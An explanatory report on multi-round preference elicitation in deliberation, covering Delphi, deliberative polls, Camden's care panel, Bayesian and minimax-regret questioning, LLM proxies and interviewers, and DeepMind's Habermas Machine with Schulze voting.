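# Learning stakeholders' preferences from repeated feedback during deliberation: methods, failures and manipulation

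## What it means to learn preferences during a deliberation

Learning preferences during a deliberation means finding out what people want from a decision by asking them several times and, between rounds, letting them see and often discuss the group's answers. Local councils do this to set priorities for public services, and medical researchers do it to agree on what clinical trials should measure. People can run the whole process by hand or use software for parts of it, including drafting the group's position. The subject draws on survey research, machine learning and social choice theory, the mathematics of turning many people's preferences into one result. The main problem is that answers change between rounds, and the organisers have to work out why.

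The London borough of Camden ran such a process between September 2025 and March 2026 on adult social care, the help that councils arrange for adults who cannot manage daily life alone. Camden Council's *We Care* (2026) reports that over 1,200 residents first told the council what would matter most to them if they or someone they loved came to need care. The project team sorted their thousands of ideas into ten themes, and a panel of 41 residents ranked them, putting "choice and control" first and affordable, fairly funded care second. The organisers had picked the panel at random to reflect the borough's population and gave it three online sessions, according to *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop* by Demos, the think tank that leads the trial. In January the council shared a summary with the public, and more than 550 residents responded. Thirty panellists returned to consider those responses,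 discuss how to pay for care, amend a draft list of expectations and vote on it. Each part of the list won between 83% and 97% support, above the 73% threshold the panel had set for consensus.

### The cycle of rounds

The general process is a cycle of asking people questions, inferring their preferences, combining them and showing the result. A *round* is one pass through this cycle, and the next round starts when people are asked again. The *stakeholders* are the people or groups whom the decision affects and whose preferences the process is meant to learn. The *convener* is whoever sets up the process, invites the participants and chooses the settings. In Camden, the convener was the council with its partners.

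A *report* is what a person says or votes in answer to the convener's question. It can be a sentence, a score, a ranking or a number. A *preference* is the person's own ranking of the options, or how strongly they favour one over another. The convener never observes preferences directly and has to infer them from reports. *Elicitation* means asking questions for that purpose. The inference is trivial when the convener takes a number at face value, but free text needs more judgement. Camden's team had to decide which theme each remark belonged to, and one panellist found the categories "a bit fuzzy around the edges".

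An *aggregation rule*, such as a vote, a mean or a median, turns the many reports into one result, and a small change in the rule can change the result a good deal. In *A Core Outcome Set for Stillbirth Care*, Bakhbakhi, Davies and colleagues (2025) wanted bereaved parents and professionals to agree on the outcomes that every study of care after a stillbirth should measure. They recruited 542 people from 29 countries, who began scoring 100 candidate outcomes from 1 to 9, where 7 or more meant "critical". Under the planned rule, an outcome went forward if over 70% of either the parents or the professionals scored it as critical and under 15% of either group gave it 3 or less. More than 77 outcomes would have passed. After the second round, the organisers raised the 70% threshold to 75% and tightened the other condition too, as their protocol allowed. With the same scores, the new rule passed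 only 65 outcomes.

How the convener groups the answers also matters. According to *The COMET Handbook*, a manual for studies of this type, pooling all stakeholders in a single panel hides disagreement between groups and makes the final list depend on how many people from each group took part. The stillbirth team kept the groups' scores separate. In the second round, each participant saw their own earlier score, the median scores of the parents and of the professionals, and a chart of the spread of each group's scores, then scored every outcome again.

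*Deliberation* is the process of taking in and weighing facts, reasons and other people's views between one report and the next. It can be limited, as when someone alone at a screen looks at two medians and a chart. Deliberation on Camden's panel was more extensive, because participants could listen to experts and argue with other residents.

### Polls, bargaining and open discussion

A single poll collects one answer per person and ends once the convener has combined them, so it cannot show whether people would keep their answers after a night's thought or a good counterargument. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, add that polls usually cover only a few judgments and leave no room to discuss other points of view, and that their results can depend on how the questions are worded. A poll does have one advantage over every later stage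 of the cycle, because no summary of the group's opinion has influenced the answers yet.

Bargaining also goes in rounds, but an offer, unlike a report, need not state what the party prefers. A union that asks for an 8% rise and settles for 4% may have wanted neither figure in particular, since both depended on what its leaders thought the employer would accept and on what a strike would cost. The parties to a negotiation also decide the result themselves by agreeing to it, whereas in a deliberation the convener applies an aggregation rule to the reports. When participants start treating their reports as offers, the convener can no longer assume that the reports state their preferences.

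Open discussion may change more minds than either. But if nobody records the participants' positions, the convener cannot tell whose views changed or by how much, and may mistake the views of the person who talked most for those of the group.

### A short history

The oldest of these methods, Delphi, dates from 1953, when Dalkey and Olaf Helmer combined repeated questionnaires with controlled feedback at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute (Dalkey, 1969, *The Delphi Method*). They asked seven experts how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to destroy the United States. The anonymous estimates ran from 50 to 5,000 at first and from 167 to 360 at the end (heise online, *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*). Dalkey and Helmer published an account ten years later (1963, *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*).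 The method spread fast but drew early criticism, and Sackman (1974, *Delphi Assessment*) judged it unreliable and scientifically unvalidated. Medical researchers still use it, and the stillbirth study is a modified Delphi. In 1988 the political scientist James Fishkin described the Deliberative Poll, in which organisers poll a random sample, give its members balanced briefing papers and time to question competing experts, and poll them again. Online opinion-mapping tools such as Polis came next. Participants write short statements and vote on one another's, while software groups the people who vote alike (Goldberg, Acosta-Navas and colleagues, 2024, *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares*). Over 18,000 people took part in one Finnish consultation on Polis in 2024 (Bertelsmann Stiftung, 2026, *Policy brief analyses 50 global AI citizen participation initiatives*). The newest methods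 use language-model mediators, such as Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, which draft a group statement from participants' written opinions and revise it using their critiques.

Much of the interest in automation comes from its speed. Tessler and colleagues cite the American consultation on who should receive donor kidneys, which took twenty years and numerous rounds to produce a widely praised formula with ten variables. A session with their mediator takes about fifteen minutes per question, but the groups have at most five people and their conclusions don't change any law.

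### Five people and a health budget

The rest of this report uses a small example. Five people must decide what share of a health budget goes to prevention, such as vaccination and screening, on a scale from 0 to 100 per cent. Their ideal shares are 10, 20, 30, 40 and 60, and each prefers a result closer to their ideal. If all five report their ideals truthfully, the mean is 32 and the median, or middle value, is 30. These two common aggregation rules therefore produce different budgets. The people at 10, 20 and 30 would prefer to use the median, while the people at 40 and 60 would prefer the mean.

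Preferences of this shape are called *single-peaked*. The options lie on one line, each person has an ideal point *p*, and on each side of *p* the person likes options less the further they are from it. Someone whose ideal is 30 must therefore prefer 40 to 50, and 20 to 10, but could rank 20 and 45 either way. The example also assumes that only distance matters, so a person prefers option *x* to option *y* whenever |*x* − *p*| is smaller than |*y* − *p*|. Under this rule, the person at 30 prefers 20, which is 10 points away, to 45, which is 15 points away.

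Real preferences need not have a single peak. A sixth person might think a half-funded screening programme is a waste of money, and so rank 60 first, 0 second and 30 last. As the share falls from 60 to 0, this person likes it less and then more again, so their preferences are not single-peaked. An ideal share also doesn't show how strongly a person cares. The person at 60 may feel strongly about prevention or only lean mildly towards it, and would report 60 either way.

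### Why an answer may change between rounds

Suppose the convener shows the five people the median of 30 and asks again. Four repeat their numbers, but the person who reported 60 now reports 45. At least six things could explain this change.

| Cause | What it means | How 60 could become 45 |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | The report varies from one asking to the next although the person's knowledge and wishes stay the same. | The person never had an exact figure in mind and might say anything from 45 to 60 on a given day. |
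| Learning | New facts or arguments change which option best serves the aims the person already has. | Screening turns out to cost less than the person had thought. |
| Change of values | The person comes to hold different aims, or to weigh the same aims differently. | The person now cares more about people who are already ill. |
| Strategy | The person gives a false report in order to move the result towards what they want. | The person still wants 60 but expects the convener to throw out extreme answers. |
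| Social pressure | The person adjusts the report to fit in with the group or to avoid its disapproval. | The person still wants 60 but dislikes standing 30 points away from the median. |
| Outside influence | Somebody else sets out to move the report. | The author of the summary wanted a low figure and left out the best case for prevention. |

Learning and a change of values both alter the preference itself, so the person now ranks the shares differently, while noise, strategy and social pressure leave it unchanged. Outside influence can overlap with any of the other causes because it describes who brought the change about, not what happened in the person's head. For example, a slanted summary works by teaching people something false or incomplete, while a threat works by pressure. Several causes can also act at once. A person who sees a median of 30 on the screen may take it as evidence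 that the others know something and may also feel pressure to move toward it.

The number the convener should use depends on why the person's report changed. If the person learned something or changed their values, the convener should use 45, and the mean falls to 29. If the change came from strategy or pressure, the person's preference is still 60 and the mean should stay at 32. If it was noise, averaging the two reports is a sensible guess, which gives 52.5 for that person and 30.5 for the group. The median is 30 in every case, so a convener who uses it here gets the same result even after misjudging the reason for the change. This would not hold if the person at 30 had moved to 35, because the median would have moved to 35 as well.

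A group result can also change when no individual report does. If the person at 60 drops out before the second round, the mean and the median of the remaining four are both 25. Dropout on this scale is common. Camden's panel shrank from 41 to 30, and Bakhbakhi and colleagues lost 40% of their participants between rounds, although on all but two outcomes those who left had given much the same median scores as those who stayed. In Camden, the two open phases and the two panel phases also drew on different sets of people, so a difference between phases is weak evidence that anybody changed their mind.

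Delphi's early experiments show how much easier this is when the question has a right answer. Dalkey asked students, most of them from UCLA, for facts they were unlikely to know exactly, such as how many telephones Africa had in 1965. Between rounds they saw the group's median and quartiles, the values that mark off the lowest and highest quarter of the answers. Because Dalkey knew the true figures, he could measure separately how strongly the revised answers moved toward the median and toward the truth. They moved toward both, but much more strongly toward the median. When the group median changed, it became more accurate in about 64% of cases. Rethinking alone did not help. One group answered the same twenty questions a day later without seeing a summary, and its median improved on nine and got worse on nine.

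Nobody can look up the true share for prevention, but Dalkey considered how one might test value judgments anyway. He noted that a simple retest can mislead, because people who recall their first answer tend to repeat it and so look steadier than they are. He also proposed that if there is a judgment the group is trying to approximate, answers should converge once people see the group's view. That is a weak test, since social pressure also produces convergence. It may also be the wrong test for preferences, because Dalkey mentions some evidence that people who are stating how they personally feel converge very little after feedback. The sequence of numbers is therefore not enough to tell the causes apart. A convener can add a comparison group that answers twice without seeing any summary, as Dalkey did, or can adopt a *strategyproof* rule, under which nobody can ever gain by a false report,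 which removes one motive for misreporting.

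## Choosing questions and updating on the answers

To find out why someone's answer changed, a convener first needs an estimate of what that person originally wanted. The convener usually gives each option a *utility*, a number for how much the person likes it, starting with a rough guess and updating it after each answer. Good questions change the guess a lot while taking little of the person's time. The convener stops when another question would not be worth the trouble.

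### Kinds of question

| Question | Example from the health budget | What it reveals | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | "How good would a 30% share be, from 1 to 10?" | Roughly how much the person likes one option | Quick, but one person's 7 may be another's 5 |
| Pairwise choice | "30% or 45%?" | Which of two options the person prefers, but not by how much | Quick, but long lists of options make a great many pairs |
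| Ranking | "Put 10, 20, 30, 45 and 60% in order." | The order of all five options, equal to ten pairwise choices | Slow when the list is long |
| Trade-off | "Would you close one clinic to pay for screening?" | How much of one thing the person would give up for another | Hard, and the person needs to know what things cost |
| Free text | "What matters most to you about this budget?" | Reasons, and options the convener had not thought of | Slow to write, and somebody has to interpret it |
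| Critique of a draft | "What would you change in this statement?" | What is missing from a specific proposal or wrong with it | The person has to read the draft, which may influence the answer |

Ratings and pairwise choices work well together. In *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, Goldberger and Rudi (2026) look for the best few items in a large pool using a limited number of human judgments. A handful of ratings shows which items are roughly good but is poor at separating items of similar quality. Pairwise choices separate close items well, but most of them are wasted at the start. Twenty proposals make 190 pairs, and learning which of the two worst is slightly better doesn't help to find the best few. Goldberger and Rudi suggest asking mainly for ratings early on and moving to comparisons once the leading items are clear. Comparisons also give information about items outside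 the pair. If someone prefers A to B and C to D, and then says they prefer B to C, the last answer raises the estimate for A and lowers the one for D.

Pairwise choices are also fast. *Knapsack Voting for Participatory Budgeting* (2020) reports timings from a 2015 vote in Boston on which public projects to fund. The median voter took 61 seconds to approve four projects out of ten and 70 seconds to fill a "knapsack" with projects that fitted the budget. Judging which project gave better value for money in each of four pairs took 14 seconds. In *Participatory Budgeting Design for the Real World* (Fairstein, Benadè and Gal, 2023), about 1,800 people voted on 10 or 20 projects, each using one of six formats. Approving a fixed number of favourites was the quickest format, but ranking every project by value for money was the slowest and the one people found hardest. People who had to divide 100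 points among the projects did worst on simple questions about the vote they had just cast, which suggests that it is hard to state exact strengths of preference.

Participants also told Fairstein and colleagues that approval expressed their preferences best, although it records less than a ranking does. In *Designing Digital Voting Systems for Citizens* (2023), by contrast, rankings and point distributions scored high for expressiveness. The most likely reason is that those participants could compare all six formats, whereas Fairstein's had seen only one. Longer ballots may put off fewer voters than conveners fear. In *Rank, Pack, or Approve*, Gelauff and Goel (2024) used data from a platform that has hosted more than 150 budgeting processes, and found that voters spent longer on complex ballots but did not abandon them more often. In most elections, however, voters picked significantly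 more expensive projects when they approved favourites than when they had to stay within the budget.

Some trade-off questions use a gamble to measure strength of preference. The convener asks whether the person would rather have a 45% share for certain, or a lottery with an 80% chance of their favourite share and a 20% chance of their least favourite. Someone who takes the certain share gives it a utility of at least 0.8, on a scale where the worst option is 0 and the best is 1. Braziunas and Boutilier (2012) use such questions in *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities*. They expect most people to find these gamble questions harder than plain comparisons, and say that people can't meaningfully compare options with more than five or six features at a time. An easier way to gauge strength, according to *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), is to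 ask whether the chosen option is slightly or significantly better.

### From choices to probabilities

People sometimes pick the option they like less, because they are tired or because the options are close. The *Bradley–Terry model* allows for this. If u(A) and u(B) are the utilities of two options, the probability that a person chooses A over B is

1 / (1 + exp(−(u(A) − u(B))))

Equal utilities give 0.5, a difference of 1 gives 0.73 and a difference of 3 gives 0.95. Only the difference matters, so adding the same amount to both utilities changes nothing. Engineers also use the formula to train *reward models*, programs that predict how much a person would approve of an output. The Habermas Machine uses one to compare its drafts.

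Suppose the convener thinks there are two equally likely possibilities: a person prefers a 30% share (A) to a 45% share (B) by one unit of utility, or prefers B to A by one unit. Under the first hypothesis the person picks A with probability 0.73, and under the second with probability 0.27. The person picks A. By Bayes' rule, the convener multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by the chance of that answer under it, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

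0.5 × 0.73 / (0.5 × 0.73 + 0.5 × 0.27) = 0.73

A second choice of A raises the probability of the first hypothesis to 0.73² / (0.73² + 0.27²) = 0.88. If the person then picks B, the probability drops back to 0.73, because the choice of B cancels out one choice of A.

The order of the answers does not affect this sum. A, A, B gives the same result as B, A, A, because the convener has assumed that the person's utilities stay fixed and that the inconsistent answer is noise. If the person learned something important just before the third question, the final B is a better guide to what they want now than the two earlier answers. The convener would then have to give older answers less weight or start again.

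### Answers given after a summary

The sum also assumes that, given a person's utilities, their answer to one question is independent of their answers to the others. *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation* (Vendrov, Lu and colleagues, 2019) states this assumption explicitly. The assumption is reasonable when a shopping site asks someone about two pairs of cameras, but it fails in a deliberation, where, between rounds, the person reads a summary that includes their own earlier answer.

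Suppose the person picks A, reads a summary reporting that participants favour A, and is asked again. Half the time they go along with the summary, and the other half they judge afresh. They will pick A with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.73 = 0.87 if they prefer it, and with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.27 = 0.63 if they prefer B. These probabilities are much closer together than 0.73 and 0.27, so the second answer is weaker evidence of which option they prefer. A second A raises the probability that they prefer A from 0.73 to 0.79, whereas an independent answer would have raised it to 0.88. If people always went along with the summary, the second answer would add no information.

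A choice of B keeps its full weight, because nobody picks B by going along with a summary that favours A. The probability therefore falls to 0.50, as it would without a summary. Conveners should give more weight to answers that disagree with the summary than to answers that repeat it. The error from ignoring the summary's influence grows with the number of rounds. After three rounds of A, a convener who treats the answers as independent will be 95% sure of the first hypothesis, when the right figure in this example is 83%.

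The one-half is invented, and real groups will differ. A convener can estimate the figure for a real group with a comparison group like Dalkey's. If 70% of the people who saw no summary repeat their first answer and 85% of those who saw one do, the 15-point gap is a rough estimate of the summary's effect, though the summary may have given some people a good reason to keep their answer.

### Picking the next question

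A convener often has far more possible questions than anyone would answer. The *expected value of information* of a question is how much the convener can expect the answer to improve the final decision. To calculate it, the convener finds the best option under each possible answer and averages the expected utilities of those options, weighted by the probability of each answer. The convener then subtracts the expected utility of the option that currently looks best.

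In the two-hypothesis example, suppose the convener must pick A or B for this person, and a wrong pick loses one unit. The pick is right with probability 0.5 before any question and 0.73 after one, so the first question is worth 0.23 units. *Preference Elicitation with Soft Attributes in Interactive Recommendation* (2023) gives the rule of stopping when a question's value falls below some tolerance or below the burden of asking it. If that burden, in the person's time and patience, is 0.03 units per question, the first question is clearly worth asking.

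The second question has a value of zero. After one A, the convener would pick A. Another A would confirm that pick, and a B would leave the odds even, making A and B equally good picks. Since neither answer can improve the decision, a convener who looks only one question ahead stops at 0.73. But two further independent answers would raise the chance of a right pick to 0.82, a gain of 0.09 for a cost of at most 0.06. Goldberger and Rudi criticise one-step rules for this reason. They instead favour early questions that reduce uncertainty about the items near the cut-off, even if no single answer could change the selection, and use the one-step rule only near the end.

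Different kinds of questions can be compared on a single scale. *QUIVER* (2026), a system for choosing among designs with several competing goals, divides the expected improvement from each possible step by the resources that step requires, then takes the step with the highest ratio. If the resource is time, a one-minute ranking has to be as informative as four fifteen-second comparisons to match their ratio.

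All this requires starting probabilities, and the convener may have no good basis for them. *Minimax regret* requires only a description of what is still possible. The *regret* of choosing option x is the utility a person loses compared with the best alternative x′. The convener looks for the worst case among all the utility functions u that fit the answers so far:

maximum regret of x = the largest possible value of u(x′) − u(x)

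The convener then provisionally chooses the option for which this worst case is smallest.

Suppose a person's ideal share for prevention is between 20 and 60%, and they lose one unit of value for each point the choice is from that ideal. A choice of 20 could be off by 40 points, but a choice of 40 could be off by at most 20, so the convener provisionally chooses 40. The convener then asks whether the ideal is above 40. If it is, the range shrinks to 40 to 60%, the choice moves to 50 and the worst-case loss falls to 10. Asking whether the ideal is above 50 then reduces it to 5. In *UCP-Networks*, Boutilier, Bacchus and Brafman (2013) stop asking when the worst-case loss drops below a threshold, or when no remaining question would reduce it by enough to outweigh the burden of asking.

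Braziunas and Boutilier tried the method on a car-rental problem with 26 features and about 61 billion possible combinations. For simulated customers, the worst-case regret fell from 0.30 to 0.05 in fewer than 40 questions, but few residents would answer 40 questions about a council budget. The method also treats every answer as certain. If someone whose ideal is 38 says "above 40" by mistake, their ideal is permanently ruled out, whereas under the Bradley–Terry model a few later answers can make up for the mistake. I expect the probabilistic approach to be the safer default for a process with real people, although neither approach protects the convener against deliberately false answers or against people with no settled view.

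### Interviews by language models

A language model can ask follow-up questions in ordinary words, so people can answer freely and the convener doesn't have to guess what they meant. In tests so far, models have asked too few questions. *PREFDISCO* (Li, Bose and colleagues, 2025) gave 21 models simulated users with hidden preferences about how they liked things explained, such as how much jargon to use. The models could ask up to five questions before answering, but asked about one and a half on average. In 61 of 210 combinations of model and task (29%), the tailored answers suited the users less well than generic answers given without asking any questions.

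Asking more questions generally went with a better fit (a correlation of 0.445). But forcing models to ask more improved the fit on social reasoning tasks and worsened it on mathematics and science. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and the preferences were about style, not policy, so the 29% figure is weak evidence of how well a current model would interview residents. It is still worth checking whether a current model stops after one question.

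*Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (Dey, Das and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a preference that someone stated earlier becomes doubtful or changes, as it can over repeated rounds of feedback. When the preference was well established, annotators choosing between replies picked the one that simply followed it 90% of the time. When it had become uncertain, they did so only 8.5% of the time, and mostly favoured replies that included a question, a check or alternatives. Eight models writing their own replies took a suitable approach in 83% of cases with an established preference, but in only 37% with an uncertain one and 48% with a revised one. Most often, the models kept acting on the old preference.

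Given four candidate replies, two of them suitable, the models picked a suitable one over 80% of the time, even when the preference was uncertain or revised. When the researchers told them which approach to take, they followed it on 95% of turns. General instructions and worked examples did not fix the problem, and special training only reduced it. A convener using a model as interviewer might do better to schedule the checks, such as confirming each person's main views at the start of every round, than to rely on the model to detect changes.

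### Programs that answer for a person

Some systems let a program, here called a *proxy*, take part in deliberations while the person is away. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public platform of this kind. A proxy interviews its user and keeps a written memory of their views. It checks the open deliberations at intervals the user sets and joins those for which it judges the memory sufficient. It writes an opinion for the user, ranks the candidate group statements and may add one of its own. If the user sends it to a particular deliberation, it first interviews them on the topic. At the time of writing, the platform had 159 proxies and 2,404 opinions.

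Low and colleagues compared how similar the opinions within each deliberation were, using a score on which 1 means identical in meaning. Opinions that proxies wrote from memory alone scored 0.745, and those written after a topic interview scored 0.649. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory opened with the same phrase. Longer memories did not make the opinions more distinctive. This suggests that when a proxy lacks specific information, much of what it writes is the language model's standard view of the topic. The evidence is thin, since only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and users of one platform may really agree. The comparison also did not test whether users would have endorsed what their proxies wrote.

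Accurate prediction requires the person's own answers. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) used 8,719 pairwise choices between policy proposals, made by 267 Brazilians during the 2022 presidential election. Several models were trained on half the participants and then predicted the other half's choices from details such as age, education and political leaning. The best model was right 77% of the time and three others about 70%, compared with 50% for guessing. All of them were more accurate for liberals and for people with a college education. These models are now old and had no interviews to draw on, but getting about one choice in four wrong would be serious if the predictions counted as votes.

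In a second study, Gudiño-Rosero simulated deliberation inside six Swiss parties, using programs that each represented one lawmaker and drew on that lawmaker's speeches and votes from 2003 to 2023. Each program stated a position on a bill, taking the side the lawmaker had actually voted for. A mediator drafted four group statements, the programs commented on what was right, missing or distorted in each, and the mediator revised the best-rated one. After five rounds, the statements usually covered more of a party's internal factions than its own press release did. This held for 10 of 12 bills for the Social Democrats, 7 of 11 for the conservative Swiss People's Party and 3 of 7 for the small Evangelical People's Party.

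The simulated lawmakers also rated the press releases, so the result depends on how good their ratings were. To check them, Gudiño-Rosero had a model rate the same press releases using the lawmakers' real speeches on those bills. The two sets of ratings had a correlation of 0.68 for the Social Democrats but only 0.22 for the Swiss People's Party. The pattern across parties was broadly similar when the speeches served as the benchmark throughout, which gives the result some support. But the positions stayed the same during all five rounds, so the simulation shows a mediator getting better at describing fixed views and doesn't show how the lawmakers themselves would have responded to one another.

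Proxies that can revise their positions don't revise them the way people do. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt a 2017 South Korean deliberative poll on whether to finish two nuclear reactors. It gave 498 simulated participants the age, sex, province, occupation and party of real respondents, and ran the exercise with six models. At the start, the share of those who took a side that favored resuming construction ranged from 29% to 89% across the models, compared with 57% in the real panel. After three rounds of discussion, every model had a majority for halting, whereas the real panel ended with 59% for resuming.

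Discussion was not the main reason for the movement, since simulated participants who saw only their own earlier remarks ended up within 9 points of those who had talked to others. On a separate set of policy questions, asking again changed 16% of the main model's answers, and about half its simulated participants switched sides over three rounds. Adding one line that reminded them of their starting position sharply reduced the switching. So a proxy will be steady if its designer stores the person's first answer and shows it to the proxy each round, and changeable otherwise, whatever the person would have done. Ten answers from one stored memory are therefore closer to one piece of evidence than to ten. A summary creates the same dependence in a human panel, but a weaker one.

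A proxy that runs for many rounds is also likely to drift. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) reports that simulations of how people revise their views became steadily less faithful as the opinions moved away from a real person's starting point. Adding demographic details and personality traits made no significant difference. It would therefore be safest to use a proxy for short stretches and get a fresh answer from the person between them.

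### Correcting a proxy

Habermolt's users can edit an opinion, tell the proxy to rewrite it, or withdraw it, and the platform then recalculates the group result. They can also edit the proxy's memory, which changes what the proxy writes in every later deliberation. Since users are away most of the time, the platform emails each of them weekly about the recent action that another language model rated most likely to misrepresent them.

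Only 8 of the 91 users who had submitted an opinion through a proxy hosted on the platform had ever revised one. We can't assume the other 83 approved of their proxies' opinions, because many of them may never have looked at them. Correcting a proxy's memory also doesn't change opinions it has already posted elsewhere, so the user has to find and fix each one, which takes longer if the proxy has been more active.

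The platform also can't tell whether a user who edits an opinion is correcting the proxy's mistake or has changed their mind. Low and colleagues suggest asking. If the proxy made a mistake, the old report was never the person's own view, and the convener should delete it from the calculation along with any other opinions that rest on the same error. If the person changed their mind, the old report was accurate at the time, and the change is evidence about the effect of the deliberation. Since the annotators in Dey and colleagues' study preferred a question when a preference had become uncertain, a proxy with no recent answer on a topic should probably show its draft to the person before the opinion counts, even though this takes back some of the time the proxy was supposed to save.

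## From individual answers to a group result

A convener who knew exactly what all five people wanted from the health budget would still have to decide what to report as the group's result. A *majority view* is an option that beats every alternative in a straight vote. A *text all can accept* is one that nobody would reject, even if it is nobody's favourite. A *set of differing views* is a short list of statements that includes something close to the position of each sizeable body of opinion.

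These can differ even in a group of five. The members' ideal shares for prevention were 10, 20, 30, 40 and 60%. Suppose each member would accept any share within 25 points of their ideal.

| Claim about the group | Result | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Majority view | 30% | The person at 60 cannot accept it |
| Text all can accept | 35% | Three of the five would rather have 30% |
| Set of two views | 20% and 50% | It does not settle the budget |

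A share of 30% wins a majority vote against any other figure, because the people at 30, 40 and 60 prefer it to anything lower and the people at 10, 20 and 30 prefer it to anything higher. Only 35% is within 25 points of both 10 and 60. A list of two statements, one for about 20% and one for about 50%, puts everyone within about 10 points of a statement, but neither figure would be acceptable to everyone.

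A convener who announces that "the group wants 30%" describes the majority correctly but leaves out the person who can't accept that figure. In *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, Revel and Pénigaud (2025) argue that a group has no single will that the right procedure could uncover. Each method has its own assumption about what makes a result representative. A poll, for example, assumes that a random sample can stand for everyone, while other methods look for statements that different kinds of people support.

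### The Habermas Machine, step by step

The Habermas Machine is the best-known attempt to write a text that all can accept. Google DeepMind named it after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher who, on the designers' reading, held that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would come to agree. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, report experiments with 5,734 people in the UK. For each question, a group of about five went through these steps:

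1. Each person spent five minutes privately writing an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The average opinion was 65 words long.
2. A language model read the opinions and wrote 16 candidate group statements.
3. A reward model predicted, from each person's opinion, how that person would rank the 16 candidates.
4. The program combined the predicted rankings with a voting rule, the Schulze method, and kept the winner. It ran the process several times, so that people had more than one statement to compare.
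5. The participants rated and ranked these statements themselves, and the same voting rule picked the winner.
6. Each person privately wrote a critique of the winning statement. The program used the opinions, the critiques and the statement itself to write revised versions, which the participants ranked again.
7. Each person chose between the best initial statement and the best revised one.

Both models were versions of Chinchilla, an older DeepMind language model. The researchers trained them on data from 2,473 people. They trained the writing model on statements that participants had rated highly, and used the Bradley–Terry formula to train the reward model on participants' rankings.

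The participants therefore vote only on drafts that have already won an election among simulated versions of themselves. If the reward model misjudges someone, that person may never see the drafts they would have liked. Tessler and colleagues (2026) warn that this could happen more often to people who write in non-standard English or struggle to put their views into words. When the researchers compared versions of the system with parts removed, the simulated election contributed more than any other part to how strongly people endorsed the statements.

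### The Schulze method

The *Schulze method* picks a winner from rankings by comparing the options in pairs. An option that beats every other one-on-one always wins, but sometimes there is no such option. Suppose three people rank three drafts in the order A, B, C, two rank them B, C, A, and two rank them C, A, B. Then A beats B by 5 to 2, B beats C by 5 to 2, and C beats A by 4 to 3, so every draft loses to another.

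The method then gives each chain of victories the strength of its weakest link. A beats B directly with 5 votes. The only chain from B to A goes through C and includes C's 4-vote win over A, so its strength is 4. Since 5 is more than 4, A ranks above B. The chain from A to C through B has a strength of 5, which is more than C's direct win of 4, so A also ranks above C and wins overall.

The researchers wanted a rule under which near-copies don't split the vote. Suppose three of five people favour the same compromise, and the language model has written it in three slightly different ways. If only first choices were counted, each version could get one vote, and a rival with two would win. Under the Schulze method, each version still beats the rival 3 to 2.

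An earlier system from the same team combined predicted strengths of approval instead of rankings. Tessler and colleagues now consider this questionable because it requires comparing how strong different people's preferences are, and because people could gain influence by exaggerating how much they like or dislike a draft.

For the health budget, the Schulze method would choose 30% over 35% because a majority prefers 30%, even though one person cannot accept it. So the voting stage finds a majority view, and any movement towards a text everybody can accept has to come from the wording of the drafts and the critiques.

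### Results against human mediators

To compare the machine with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each as the mediator. The mediators had some training in writing group statements, though they were not professionals, and earned a bonus whenever the group preferred their statement. Participants saw one statement from the machine and one from the mediator, and preferred the machine's 56% of the time. They also endorsed the machine's statements more strongly, even after the researchers allowed for their greater length (126 words on average, against 105).

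A separate panel of 155 people judged the machine's statements clearer, more informative and better at capturing the majority's perspective than the human mediators' statements. Their ratings did not differ significantly on whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority view. The machine's 56–44 lead over briefly trained amateurs is modest, and is weak evidence of how it would do against an experienced facilitator. It had a clearer advantage in speed, taking seconds while the human mediators took several minutes.

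Neither side used critiques in that comparison. The researchers studied critiques in three other sets of groups, with a total of 1,692 participants. In their final choices, participants preferred the revised statement to the initial one 64% to 68% of the time. The researchers ran another experiment, with 245 participants, to test whether people simply prefer whatever they have worked on longest. Everyone wrote critiques, but the machine used them for only some of the new statements. Groups ranked the statements that used critiques higher, which suggests that the content of the critiques made a difference.

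### Movement of opinion

The participants also stated their position on each question before and after the session. The researchers scored each group's agreement as the percentage on one side minus the percentage on the other, so a 4–1 split scores 60 and a 3–2 split scores 20. Agreement rose by about 8 points on average. In the first of the three sets of groups, the proportion that were unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

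Another 372 people read and rated one another's opinions but saw no group statements, and their agreement did not change. So exposure to other people's views is not enough to explain the movement. An exploratory analysis found similar convergence in the rounds where a human mediator's statement beat the machine's, so a good common text may have this effect whether a person or an AI writes it.

It is harder to tell whether people's preferences changed. When asked directly, participants reported moving closer to the group in 30% of rounds and not changing their view in 60%. Yet in two-thirds of rounds, they chose the final group statement over their own original text as the best expression of what they now thought. Someone whose view hadn't changed could still choose the group statement because it expressed that view better than their own text did. Writing in private removes the pressure of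 seeing and hearing other people, and participants almost never reported unwanted pressure to adopt a view. But a statement presented as the group's is still a cue about what others think.

The researchers repeated the procedure with 200 people chosen to match the UK population, over three weekly one-hour sessions in spring 2023. All the groups discussed the same nine questions, and opinion shifted in a consistent direction on five. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit did not change. The assembly had no expert witnesses or fact-finding stage, so any learning came from the other participants and the machine's text.

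A machine that favoured one side could produce the same pattern. The researchers therefore tested whether groups shown more statements leaning towards "agree" also moved further in that direction, and found no significant link. This is somewhat reassuring, but a test on this scale could miss a small bias.

### The weight of minorities

About 77% of the rounds in the three main sets of groups began with some disagreement. The majority side gained members in 29 to 32% of rounds, and the minority side did in 20 to 26%.

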